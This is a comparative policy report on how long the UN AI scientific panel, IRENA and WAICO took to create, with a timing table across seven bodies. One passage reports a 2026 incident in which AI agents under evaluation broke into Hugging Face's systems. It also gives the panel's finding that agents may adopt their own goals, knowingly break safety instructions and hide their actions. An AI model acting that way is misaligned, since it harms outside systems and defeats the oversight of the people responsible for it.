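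*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published by Tech Policy Press, objects that the panel's reports follow a political calendar it doesn't control. That calendar surely made the report less thorough, but it also explains why governments had a report by July. The UN's climate panel, whose member governments review drafts and approve summaries, takes six to seven years over each round of reports.

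The first session of the dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. A few days earlier, a reporter had asked why the panel didn't recommend an international body to examine AI models before their release. Bengio and Ressa replied that the panel doesn't make recommendations, and Ressa said that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". That overstated the dialogue's power. Under the resolution, its co-chairs write a summary of the discussion, and governments can't adopt rules or create a body there. Governments are due to meet again in New York in 2027. That year, the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue.

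### How long it took

The interim report of December 2023 is the best starting point for measuring the panel's lead time because it described the panel's main job, though not its form. The count could also start from the final report of September 2024, which named the institution, and the lead time would then be just under a year and a half. The founding decision and the formal start both date from 26 August 2025.

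The panel's first meeting, on 3 March 2026, is a reasonable date for its working start, because by then it had members, leaders and a secretariat. The panel had no staff or budget of its own, so it only loosely meets that part of the definition.

| What one counts | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in principle to founding decision | 22 September 2024 | 26 August 2025 | Just over 11 months |
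| Founding decision to appointment of members | 26 August 2025 | 12 February 2026 | Five and a half months |
| Founding decision to working start | 26 August 2025 | 3 March 2026 | Just over six months |
| Founding decision to first report | 26 August 2025 | 1 July 2026 | Just over ten months |
| Founding decision to first session of the dialogue | 26 August 2025 | 6 July 2026 | Just over ten months |
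| First official proposal to working start (panel's lead time) | December 2023 | 3 March 2026 | Just over two years and two months |

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who led research for the advisory body, counts differently but reaches a similar figure. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, she calls the panel's creation a "two-year endeavour", counting from the advisory body's creation in 2023 to the resolution.

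The panel took less time to create than UNAIDS, UN Women or ODET, but governments were also creating much less. It needed 40 volunteers and some help from existing offices, whereas UNAIDS needed 164 approved posts and an agreement among six agencies.

### A comment on a current incident

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, six and a half months after its first meeting and less than three months after its first report. The brief covered a case that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York for the Assembly.

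The press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarizes the brief. Researchers had warned that humans could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal (one its developers did not intend), the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed this. Bengio said that all three were now present in a real system. The panel found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

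That was quick for a panel of volunteers. Governments had made it possible by letting the panel choose its subjects and publish without their approval. Briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, according to Oweke, which saves time at some risk to their quality.

But the brief appeared after the incident was over, and a government whose own systems had been at risk would have needed the information weeks earlier. The UN's website calls the panel an "early-warning system", which is fair if it means warning governments about trends. The panel's mandate is to assess existing research. No government or company has to report incidents to it, none of its members is on duty to check them, and it doesn't have to write about the next one. Another of its briefs, listed on 20 November in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, was about what countries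 need to benefit from AI.

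## The International Renewable Energy Agency, created outside the UN

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), based in Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), advises governments on renewable energy. Germany, Denmark and Spain led its creation as a treaty-based organization after UN talks on renewable energy had failed. It is the main test of whether creating a body outside the UN saves time. States signed its treaty less than ten months after their first preparatory conference, but took more than two more years to get the agency working.

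### The idea before 2007

At a UN energy conference in Nairobi in August 1981, many developing countries asked industrialized countries for money and technology, and for an international organization to monitor their commitments. The industrialized countries refused. Oil prices then fell and governments lost interest, according to *IRENA and Germany's Foreign Renewable Energy Policy* (Roehrkasten and Westphal, 2013), which draws on interviews with almost twenty people involved in the agency's founding.

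Hermann Scheer, a Social Democratic member of the German parliament, revived the idea in 1990. He wanted a UN agency for solar energy that would do for renewables what the International Atomic Energy Agency had done for nuclear power. Austria suggested it to the General Assembly that year, and a UN expert group included it in its proposals, but the committee preparing the 1992 Rio conference left it off the agenda. Scheer thought that other organizations feared a competitor and that many governments were too unhappy with existing UN bodies to want another. In 2000 he proposed an agency outside the UN instead.

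His government took another seven years to act. The governing parties put the agency into their coalition agreement in 2002, but the environment minister, a Green, was reluctant to promote an idea closely tied to a Social Democrat. His ministry also wanted a UN environment organization, a proposal that failed at Rio in 2012, and didn't want to campaign for two new bodies at once.

In 2004 Germany hosted a conference on renewable energy in Bonn. IRENA dates official support for the agency to this conference, but the governments' declaration didn't mention the agency. The support came from a parallel meeting of parliamentarians, which Scheer chaired. After the 2005 election his party held the environment, development and foreign ministries, and the ministers were finally willing to listen to him.

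### Why the founders left the UN

In 2006 and 2007 Germany tried to get the UN Commission on Sustainable Development to agree on targets for renewable energy. The G77 opposed them, with the Gulf states particularly firm, and the talks ended without an agreement. The German environment ministry then gave up on a UN consensus and looked for countries that already agreed with it.

Germany could have asked the General Assembly to create the agency by majority vote. But governments that had just blocked a set of targets would probably also have fought over the agency's mandate and any request for money from the UN's regular budget.

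The founders also rejected the International Energy Agency (IEA), which industrialized countries had set up after the oil shocks of the 1970s. The IEA admitted only developed countries, and its critics thought it favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power. They pointed out that in 1998 it had predicted 47.7 gigawatts of wind power worldwide by 2020, a level the world reached in 2004. The political scientist Thijs Van de Graaf argues in *Fragmentation in Global Energy Governance* that this distrust explains why IEA members created a rival. Claude Mandil, a former head of the IEA, told him that agencies for a single type of energy turn into lobbyists for it.

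Denmark and Spain joined the campaign in 2008. Both promoted renewables at home, and Denmark was about to host the 2009 climate summit. They had commercial reasons too, since seven of the world's ten largest wind turbine manufacturers in 2007 were Danish, Spanish or German.

### From Berlin to Bonn

Germany first sent three former ambassadors to sound out governments in Africa, Asia and the Americas. In 2008 it presented a concrete proposal at a conference in Washington, then held the first preparatory conference in Berlin on 10 and 11 April, which 60 states attended.

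Germany deliberately proposed a mild plan, under which the agency would advise governments on request and write no regulations, although Scheer had wanted it to set standards. During the talks, governments also decided that the agency wouldn't finance projects itself. They avoided choosing between technologies by including every kind of renewable energy, even large dams and biofuels, as long as countries used it sustainably.

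Two workshops in Berlin that summer covered the treaty, funding and a first work programme. On 23 and 24 October, 51 states agreed in Madrid on the treaty text and the procedure for choosing a headquarters and a head.

Until the signing, in Bonn on 26 January 2009, Germany had invited only countries that it considered important or interested. It invited all UN members to the signing. The environment minister wanted to finish before that year's election campaign, and the government hoped that moving fast would leave opponents less time to organize. German officials had hoped for about 50 signatures and got 75. Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States didn't sign that day.

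### Hiring before the treaty was in force

The treaty would enter into force thirty days after the 25th ratification, and nobody knew when that would be. To avoid waiting, the signatories set up a preparatory commission, a temporary body that builds a new organization before its treaty takes effect.

They did this with a separate decision on the day of the signing. IRENA's *Resolution on Establishing a Preparatory Commission for the International Renewable Energy Agency* (2009) gave the commission legal personality, so it could sign contracts and employ people. It could also appoint an interim head, choose an interim seat, set up an interim secretariat and start on the agency's work. Contributions were voluntary, so no government took on a binding debt before its parliament had approved the treaty.

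The commission then worked through the following steps:

1. On 27 January 2009, the day after the signing, it adopted rules of procedure and invited bids to host the secretariat. It had no staff, so a committee of member states under a German chair did the administrative work.
2. On 29 and 30 June, in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, it chose Abu Dhabi as interim seat and Hélène Pelosse, a French official, as interim director-general. It also adopted rules on money and staff. IRENA's *Decision on the 2009 Budget* (2009) gave her $6.175 million for the next six months and a provisional list of 50 posts.
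3. In September the secretariat moved into borrowed offices with about 25 desks. Pelosse relied at first on consultants and on secondees, officials whom governments lend to an organization. Governments offered 37 secondees, and she had selected 13 by January. More than 700 other people applied directly, according to IRENA's *Report of the Third Session of the Preparatory Commission* (2010).
4. On 17 January 2010 the commission approved a budget of $13.7 million for the year. The secretariat had 15 staff, eight of them secondees.
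5. By late October 2010 it had 39 staff, and the commission signed an agreement with the UAE on the secretariat's legal status there.

Israel deposited the 25th ratification on 8 June 2010, and the treaty entered into force on 8 July. By then the interim secretariat had been hiring and spending for about a year.

That head start produced less than it might have. Lack of money wasn't the obstacle, since the commission received $5.3 million in 2009 and still had about $4 million at the end of the year, according to IRENA's *Report on the activities of the Preparatory Commission* (2011). But it had to write job descriptions, staff rules and accounting procedures from scratch, all of which a new UN office would have taken from the UN Secretariat. IRENA's *Decision on the 2010 Work Programme and Budget* (2010) still made setting up its own secretariat the first priority for that year and allocated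 a third of planned spending to administrative support.

### Abu Dhabi's offer

German officials left the choice of headquarters open at the founding conference so that governments hoping to host the agency would have a reason to join. The tactic worked, but it also brought in competitors, and Germany lost its own bid to host.

Bonn, Vienna, Copenhagen and Abu Dhabi bid to host the agency. Germany offered about $11 million, while the UAE offered $136 million over the first six years and promised to cover the agency's logistics, so that members' contributions could pay for staff and projects. The Abu Dhabi Fund for Development added $50 million a year for seven years to finance renewable energy projects in developing countries. UAE diplomats lobbied hard, especially in Africa and the Arab world, arguing that few international organizations had their headquarters outside industrialized countries.

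The UAE was also the first state to ratify the treaty, eleven days before the decision. Supporters of the bids had by then helped push the number of signatories above 130. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA)*, 22 states signed on 29 June 2009, the day the commission chose the seat. Bonn and Vienna withdrew their bids, as Gulf News' *France's Helene Pelosse named head of Irena* reported, and the delegates chose Abu Dhabi by acclamation. Germany had not nominated a candidate for director-general for fear of harming Bonn's chances, so it got neither the seat nor the post.

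The UAE, as host, saved the new agency a good deal of practical work by providing free offices and furniture and subsidizing staff housing. But the contest left the agency without a seat for its first five months, and the compromise that followed spread it over three cities, with a technology centre planned for Bonn and a liaison office for Vienna. The Bonn centre didn't open in 2010, and most of that year's planned work on technology didn't happen. Austria had still not ratified the treaty in 2013, which held up the Vienna office. It finally ratified in December 2020.

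### The departure of Hélène Pelosse

Members had agreed on how much each should contribute in 2010, using an adjusted version of the UN's scale, but they had no legal duty to pay. By June the commission had received only about $5 million, and it froze all spending. Its income for the year reached $6.75 million, about half the budget. The United States and Japan, whose shares together came to $5.2 million, paid nothing.

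Some governments said they were withholding money because of poor financial management. At the commission's October meeting, many speakers regretted that a lack of money had held up the year's work. IRENA's report of the meeting also mentions the global financial crisis. Both explanations may be true, and either would have been enough for a finance ministry to delay a voluntary payment.

Pelosse resigned on 19 October 2010, less than sixteen months after her appointment. In AFP's *Fearful Frenchwoman replaced as renewables agency chief* (2010), she said the UAE had intimidated her and forced her out. An anonymous member of the administrative committee blamed her own missteps, such as declaring her opposition to nuclear power on the agency's website. Scheer, who died that month, had accused the committee of obstructing her.

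Norway's audit office later found missing documents and unusually high staff benefits at the agency, and could not confirm that all transactions in 2010 were valid, according to The National's *Irena clean energy body takes historic step*. These findings support the complaints about management, but they don't establish what happened between Pelosse and the host government.

Her deputy, Adnan Amin, a Kenyan with long experience in the UN, took over on 1 November. He started no new recruitment that year, took back spending authority from other managers, and arranged for the World Food Programme to handle purchasing when necessary. IRENA's *Annual report of the Interim Director-General to the fifth session* (2011) describes a secretariat still occupied mainly with its own finances and procedures. Amin's controls were necessary but came more than a year after the agency started spending.

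### How long it took

The founding decision is the signing of the treaty on 26 January 2009, and the formal start is its entry into force on 8 July 2010. The best date for the working start is 4 April 2011, when the first Assembly of member states opened in Abu Dhabi. Over two days, the members confirmed the seat, elected a council and completed the handover from the commission to the agency. IRENA had 42 staff by then, still well short of the 120 that IPS's *Clean and Green Gets a New Champion* (2009) reported at the founding.

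The start of the agency's work could be dated as early as 2010, when the interim secretariat began studies and a database. But the secretariat froze its spending for half of that year and put much of its effort into organizing itself.

The body proposed in 1981 would have monitored rich countries' commitments, which is too different from IRENA's role for this to count as the first official proposal. Austria's 1990 suggestion was closer, but it was for a UN agency and only asked governments to consider one. The German plan at the Berlin conference closely matches the final agency, so 10 April 2008 is the most useful starting date. Counting from the Washington conference would add a few weeks.

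| What one counts | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi conference to working start | August 1981 | 4 April 2011 | Just over 29 and a half years |
| First official proposal to founding decision | 10 April 2008 | 26 January 2009 | Just over nine and a half months |
| Founding decision to choice of seat and interim head | 26 January 2009 | 30 June 2009 | Just over five months |
| Founding decision to formal start | 26 January 2009 | 8 July 2010 | Just over 17 months |
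| Founding decision to working start | 26 January 2009 | 4 April 2011 | Just over two years and two months |
| First official proposal to working start (lead time) | 10 April 2008 | 4 April 2011 | Six days short of three years |

### What leaving the UN gained and cost

Creating the agency outside the UN probably saved years of negotiation. Governments took nearly three years and eight months to agree on UN Women, even though hardly anyone opposed it in principle. UN talks on renewable energy had produced nothing comparable since 1981. In Berlin and Madrid, opponents couldn't delay the agency to win concessions on other subjects, as some states did with UN Women.

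Still, Scheer had been proposing an agency outside the UN since 2000, and nothing came of it until a large government agreed to lead. High fuel prices and growing concern about the climate also helped in 2007 and 2008. A government that copied Germany's route without those advantages might wait just as long.

Waiting for 25 ratifications after the signing used up part of the time the founders had saved before it. The ratifications came quickly for a treaty, and *The International Renewable Energy Agency* (Urpelainen and Van de Graaf, 2015) found that IRENA was ratified notably fast compared with other recent institutions. The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization later chose a lower ratification threshold.

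Some parliaments seem to have hurried to ratify in time for the April 2011 Assembly. A French Senate report explained that France had to ratify before the Assembly to take part. Membership began thirty days after ratification, and eight states, including France, Spain and the United States, deposited their ratifications in the first four days of March, just in time to take part as members. Spain, which had helped to found the agency, took more than two years to join it.

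The founders' freedom to choose their partners didn't last. Once it was clear that the agency would go ahead, governments that had opposed it joined to influence it from inside. The United States, Britain, Japan and Australia signed in June 2009, then worked together to limit the budget and confine the agency's work to developing countries, according to Roehrkasten and Westphal. The founders had kept one safeguard, a rule that two objecting states can't block a consensus in the Assembly. Van de Graaf still thinks the agency could become as slow as the UN bodies it was meant to avoid, because it has so many members and decides by near-consensus.

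Other large countries stayed out for years. China became a member in January 2014, Russia in 2015 and Canada in 2019. Brazil applied in 2018 but hadn't joined by May 2026. Such absences matter less for an advisory agency than they would for one that needed information from every major country.

IRENA also duplicated some of the IEA's work on statistics and policy, and the two distrusted each other until they signed a partnership agreement in January 2012 (Van de Graaf, *How IRENA is reshaping the global energy architecture*). *A place in the sun* (Overland and Reischl, 2020) cites a view that IRENA gave the IEA a "salutary shock", but notes that researchers had done little systematic work comparing the two.

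Members have had to pay their contributions since the treaty entered into force, but they can still leave. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw from 66 international organizations, including IRENA. The United States was paying about 22 per cent of the agency's budget, and The Circuit's *IRENA hunts for funds at UAE summit amid Trump climate cuts* reported doubts that it would keep paying during the required year's notice. Being part of the UN might not have protected IRENA, since the 66 also included the UN's climate convention.

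## The World AI Cooperation Organization, 2025 to 2026

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a treaty organization based in Shanghai, set up to help governments share AI technology, train people and coordinate their rules. China proposed it on 26 July 2025, and 29 states signed its treaty on 16 July 2026. Like IRENA, it is outside the UN, but its treaty needs only three ratifications to enter into force, while IRENA's needed 25. China was the first to ratify, in early November 2026.

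### From proposal to signature

Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The government already had Shanghai in mind as the provisional seat, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). The planned activities included training, research partnerships and sharing open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. These plans were close to what states later signed, so the announcement is a sound date for the first official proposal. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in 2023, was a general statement of policy.

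Little about the drafting talks is public. President Xi Jinping promoted the plan at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea on 1 November 2025, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 17 June 2026, Chinese officials said at a press conference that they were speeding up the work, CGTN (2026) reported. The signing was 29 days away, but no country had formally announced that it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It is hard to tell how much the other 28 governments changed China's text, or whether they tried. During the UN's talks on its AI panel, by contrast, anyone could follow the dispute from draft to draft.

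Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The other signatories included Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Dominica signed on 30 July. Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). This brought the total to 37 states, and one more had signed by early November.

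### Does it exist yet?

The day after the signing, the state news agency Xinhua announced the organization's creation in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the conference, Xi spoke of its "establishment". But Xinhua's report on the ceremony, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), says WAICO "will be" an independent organization.

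Signing the treaty did not establish the organization. A state television report of 19 July, carried in Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), called the signing an important stage and the treaty a basis for formally establishing the organization later. Chinese statements call the signatories "founding members", but signing alone doesn't make a state a member before the treaty is in force.

China's legislature ratified the treaty on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China had been the first to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members. He still described the organization as in preparation and promised to move it towards actual operation, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). He did not name a head of the secretariat or mention any staff or opening date.

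The treaty was therefore not in force when China ratified it, and two more states had to follow.

| What one counts | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official proposal to founding decision | 26 July 2025 | 16 July 2026 | Ten days short of one year |
| Founding decision to first ratification | 16 July 2026 | 6 November 2026 | Just under four months |
| Founding decision to formal start | 16 July 2026 | Not reached by 9 November 2026 | Nearly four months so far |
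| First official proposal to working start (lead time) | 26 July 2025 | Not reached by 9 November 2026 | Over 15 months so far |

China took slightly longer to get from a proposal to a signed treaty than Germany did with IRENA, which took nine and a half months. China then ratified WAICO's treaty faster than the UAE, the first state to ratify IRENA's, which did so nearly five months after the signing. IRENA had a seat and an interim head 155 days after its treaty was signed. WAICO already has its seat and would need a head by 18 December 2026 to match that.

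### How the design saves time

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has gone through the treaty article by article and calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state". Having one state in charge saves time. UNAIDS lost months while six agencies argued over who would direct it, and IRENA's members spent five months choosing among four cities to host it. WAICO's members didn't have to choose a host city because the government that proposed the organization had offered one on the first day.

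China will presumably pay most of the early costs too, but the treaty also provides for annual contributions from members, and for donations from governments, companies, individuals and others if WAICO's council approves them. WAICO can also earn money from joint projects. For the members' shares, the treaty uses the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. Magliveras finds the choice hard to explain. One advantage is that governments didn't have to negotiate a new scale, although the council must still set the amounts and may consider each country's ability to pay.

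WAICO also has a simple structure. Its member states make decisions in a Council, and a Secretariat carries them out. IRENA has a secretariat, an assembly of all its members and a smaller elected council, so its founders also had to negotiate how to fill the council's seats.

The treaty also places few obligations on its members. According to the state television report, joining won't unnecessarily limit a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. A member can leave on a year's notice. Germany had made IRENA easy to join in much the same way.

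Many details are still missing. Members elect a chairperson every year, but Magliveras notes that the treaty doesn't describe the chairperson's powers. He expects the Council to settle them in its rules of procedure. The Council must also adopt financial regulations. After the July signings, SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China, reported in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that WAICO was still finalizing its leadership and governance.

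Leaving these matters open surely made the treaty quicker to sign, but someone still has to settle them, and that could take a while, as it did for IRENA's first staff.

### Three ratifications

IRENA needed 25 ratifications, which took more than sixteen months. WAICO needs only three, so it can start as soon as two governments besides China have finished their domestic procedures, however long the other 35 take. The low threshold also serves part of the purpose of IRENA's preparatory commission, because WAICO can hire staff before most of its founders have ratified.

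Magliveras accepts that the low threshold should guarantee an early start, but he thinks it could produce an international organization in little more than name. The Council can meet when two-thirds of the members are present. It decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Applied to different numbers of members, those rules give the following results:

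| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes needed if everyone at that meeting votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

With three members, two could make every decision. Magliveras says that one vote in favour would be enough, but this is true only if the other member present abstains, because one vote out of two is less than two-thirds. His figure of 13 votes for 29 members is also one too low if 20 members attend and all vote. These corrections don't change his main point. He writes that WAICO would become a "bilateral arrangement", which would defeat the purpose of creating an international organization, and that its future would be in doubt if few other states ratified.

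Chinese officials have partly answered this. Any state can apply to join, subject to the Council's approval, and Guo said China hoped more would. They also want WAICO to start as early as possible so that developing countries can benefit from training and technology. A three-member organization could open an office and start running courses while other parliaments were still debating. Its first meetings might prompt those parliaments to move faster, as IRENA's first Assembly seems to have done.

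Open membership can't make a government ratify, though, as Spain's long delay in joining IRENA showed.

If WAICO opens with three members, China and one other government could in practice settle its finances, its procedures and perhaps the choice of its first head. Later members would have to accept those decisions or find the votes to change them. China would have great influence in any case as sponsor and host. SESEC leaves open whether the organization will be genuinely pluralist or a way for its members to adopt Chinese-led standards.

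With thirty-eight signatures, WAICO is unlikely to stay at three members for long. The objection is stronger for the first year or so, when the Council will make the decisions that the treaty put off.

### Who is missing

SESEC lists the first 37 signatories, of which China is by far the strongest AI power. The United States hasn't signed, nor has any member of the European Union. Britain, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Israel are also absent from the list, as are Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which might have seemed likelier to join a body based in Asia. The list has 16 states that SESEC counts as Asian (including Russia), 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, three from Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia) and none from Oceania.

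The 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, according to a Chinese estimate cited by SESEC. SESEC adds that most have limited technological capabilities. Analysts see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the EU's AI Act, according to TNW, so the membership largely fits that purpose.

Magliveras doubts that some of the absent governments will ever be interested, particularly the European Union, because it already has binding AI rules. The United States' absence probably has more to do with its rivalry with China. At the UN's dialogue on AI a week before the signing, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good. Having China draft the treaty and host the organization made the process faster, but it also gave the United States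 a good reason to stay out.

### What the treaty says about risks

One of the four purposes in the treaty is to address AI's risks, challenges and impacts collectively while promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI. The treaty puts this in general terms and limits WAICO to civilian AI. By Magliveras's account, its functions are to:

- match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it;
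- help countries build up their AI skills and resources;
- align national strategies, rules and technical standards;
- support joint science and open-source projects;
- promote AI governance worldwide and bring it closer to the UN's own process;
- cooperate with other international organizations.

None of these covers receiving reports of AI incidents, checking them or warning governments. Neither do the priorities that state television described after the signing: training and other help for developing countries, practical cooperation between suppliers and users, and support for the UN's role.

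WAICO could take on such work later. According to SESEC, its Council may set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, so an alert unit might not need a new treaty. But a duty to report serious incidents would constrain members, and China has been promising governments that joining brings no unnecessary constraints. A voluntary scheme would be easier to agree on but would probably collect fewer of the important reports.

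Even a compulsory scheme would miss much with WAICO's present membership. The incident that the UN's scientific panel examined in September 2026 involved agents under evaluation at OpenAI, an American company, and WAICO's members would have had no right to ask the company or its government for the facts. The Council can invite non-members as observers, but observers wouldn't have to report anything. The American and Chinese governments were also already preparing for their own AI talks.

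## What speeds up or slows down a new body

Six of the seven bodies have started work, with a median lead time of just under three years. The numbers in brackets in the table are months, rounded to the nearest month. They are counted from the first official proposal in the founding-decision column, and from the founding decision in the next two columns.

| Body | Route | Predecessor body | First official proposal | Founding decision | Formal start | Working start | Lead time in months |
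|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP | Resolution | Stockholm conference secretariat | 16 June 1972 | 15 Dec 1972 (6) | 15 Dec 1972 (0) | 12 June 1973 (6) | 12 |
| UNAIDS | Resolution | WHO's AIDS programme | 14 May 1993 | 26 July 1994 (14) | 1 Jan 1996 (17) | 1 Jan 1996 (17) | 32 |
| UN Women | Resolution | Four UN units | 9 Nov 2006 | 2 July 2010 (44) | 1 Jan 2011 (6) | 1 Jan 2011 (6) | 50 |
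| ODET | Resolution | Technology envoy's office | June 2019 | 24 Dec 2024 (66) | 1 Jan 2025 (8 days) | 1 Jan 2025 (8 days) | 66 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Resolution | None, but borrowed staff | Dec 2023 | 26 Aug 2025 (20) | 26 Aug 2025 (0) | 3 March 2026 (6) | 26 |
| IRENA | Treaty | None | 10 April 2008 | 26 Jan 2009 (10) | 8 July 2010 (17) | 4 April 2011 (26) | 36 |
| WAICO | Treaty | None | 26 July 2025 | 16 July 2026 (12) | Not reached by 9 Nov 2026 | Not reached by 9 Nov 2026 | Over 15 so far |

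The global dialogue on AI has the same founding decision as the panel and held its first session ten months later.

| Interval | Median | Range | Bodies counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official proposal to founding decision | 14 months | 6 to 66 months | 7 |
| Founding decision to formal start | 3 months | Same day to 17 months | 6 |
| Founding decision to working start | 6 months | 8 days to 26 months | 6 |
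| First official proposal to working start (lead time) | 34 months | 12 to 66 months | 6 |

The three-month median for the formal start is not very useful, because no body took close to three months. Three existed within eight days of the founding decision, and the others took six or seventeen months. The last two medians are more reliable. Whenever WAICO opens, the median time from founding decision to working start will stay at about six months, and the median lead time will be between 32 and 36 months.

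Lead times depend heavily on the starting date. UNEP's is 12 months, or 61 if counted from Sweden's request for a conference. ODET's is 66 months, or nine if counted from the draft Compact of April 2024. The panel, UNAIDS and IRENA also have more than one possible starting date, and only UN Women and WAICO have one obvious date. The median is about 20 months using the latest date for every body and about 55 using the earliest.

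The median of six months from founding decision to working start doesn't have this problem, but it depends on what counts as working. If UNAIDS counted as working only once it had filled half its posts, UN Women once it had its own strategic plan, and the panel once it had published a report, the median would be about eleven months.

Except for UNEP, the bodies that governments agreed on faster took longer to open. IRENA took 10 months to agree and another 26 to open, UNAIDS 14 and then 17, the panel 20 and then 6, UN Women 44 and then 6, and ODET 66 months and then eight days. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the panel and UN Women took almost the same time to open. The likely reason for the pattern is that a quick agreement tends to leave questions about staff, money and control that must be settled before the body can work. UNEP was an exception because its preparatory committee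 had spent two years on such questions before the count began.

So a condition that shortens one stage may lengthen the other, and it makes sense to test each proposed cause against both.

### Predecessors, leaders and deadlines

After the founding decision, inheriting a working team seems to make more difference than anything else in the table. ODET opened in eight days because six people carried on working under a new name. UN Women and UNEP also inherited working teams and took six months each.

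A predecessor body saves time only if its staff move to the new one. UNAIDS replaced a working WHO programme but recruited its own staff one by one, and it opened with about half its posts empty.

A predecessor may even slow the decision to found a new body. Governments took longest to agree on UN Women and ODET, the two bodies that took over the most complete existing units. Managers facing a merger have something to lose, as some did in the units merged into UN Women. Governments may also have felt less pressure to create a digital office while an envoy was already doing much of its work, though this is a guess.

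Appointing a leader early helps most when there are already staff to lead. The Assembly elected Strong on the day it created UNEP, and he kept many of the conference staff. Piot had a year to prepare UNAIDS, but he couldn't hire anyone for the first six months because there was no board to approve it. IRENA's interim head had no team to take over.

Fixed deadlines have a similarly mixed record. The Stockholm conference gave governments a deadline for settling UNEP's design, and the July 2026 dialogue gave the AI panel one for its first report. Both groups finished on time. UNAIDS also opened on time, but its country offices were not yet fully staffed. A deadline can get diplomats to agree on a text or experts to finish a draft, but it does little to shorten the months a recruit needs to leave another job and move to Geneva.

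### Sponsors, treaties and crises

Germany took ten months to go from a concrete plan for IRENA to a signed treaty, and China took twelve for WAICO. The median for the five UN bodies was twenty months. A government that is willing to pay for a new body can write the first draft, invite the countries most likely to agree and arrange the signing.

A Secretary-General has less power to speed up the creation of a new body. UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2025) reported in March that Guterres had urged the General Assembly to act swiftly to establish the AI panel. The Assembly adopted the resolution five months later.

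A sponsor's money helped IRENA less once states had signed. The United Arab Emirates gave the agency money and free offices, but it still had the longest wait in the table between the founding decision and the start of work. It was short of staff and procedures, which a host government can't simply provide. WAICO also has a host, but in early November 2026 it still had no announced head.

**Resolution or treaty.** A resolution can create a body immediately, while a treaty must first be ratified. UNEP and the AI panel existed on the day of the vote, whereas IRENA waited 17 months for ratifications. But UNAIDS, which needed no treaty, also took 17 months to start formally, while its agencies negotiated with each other. And governments took 44 months to agree on the resolution that created UN Women, more than four times as long as IRENA's founders took to agree on a treaty.

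The effect of a low ratification threshold is harder to judge, because WAICO is the only case with one and it hasn't started. IRENA would have formally started earlier if its treaty had needed three ratifications, like WAICO's, instead of 25. But it probably wouldn't have started work much sooner, because its interim secretariat was already hiring before the treaty took effect.

A crisis can help a new body get started, but governments can agree that a problem is serious and still disagree about who should be in charge of it. High fuel prices and worry about the climate helped IRENA's founders in 2007 and 2008. AIDS was a far worse emergency, yet governments that all called it urgent still took two years and seven months to open UNAIDS.

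### What causes delay

Tying a new body to a wider reform can greatly delay it, as happened with UN Women, which some governments held back to win concessions on other subjects. ODET was also part of a package, but the package helped it. The draft Compact mentioned a digital office in April 2024, and governments approved one before the end of the year. A deadline may explain the difference. The Compact had to be ready for the September 2024 summit, where the president of Namibia said that the Pact for the Future had taken 18 months to negotiate, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024). The reforms that included UN Women had no such deadline, so any government could wait for a better offer.

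Disputes over a headquarters can be heated, but they need not delay a new body. UNEP's staff worked in Geneva while governments argued about Nairobi in a separate resolution. IRENA did lose time, because its founders chose the interim head at the same meeting as the seat, five months after the signing. Disputes over control have caused longer delays. ECOSOC took nine months to settle who would sit on the UNAIDS board, and until then nobody could authorize recruitment. Governments spent most of 2025 on a similar question about the AI panel.

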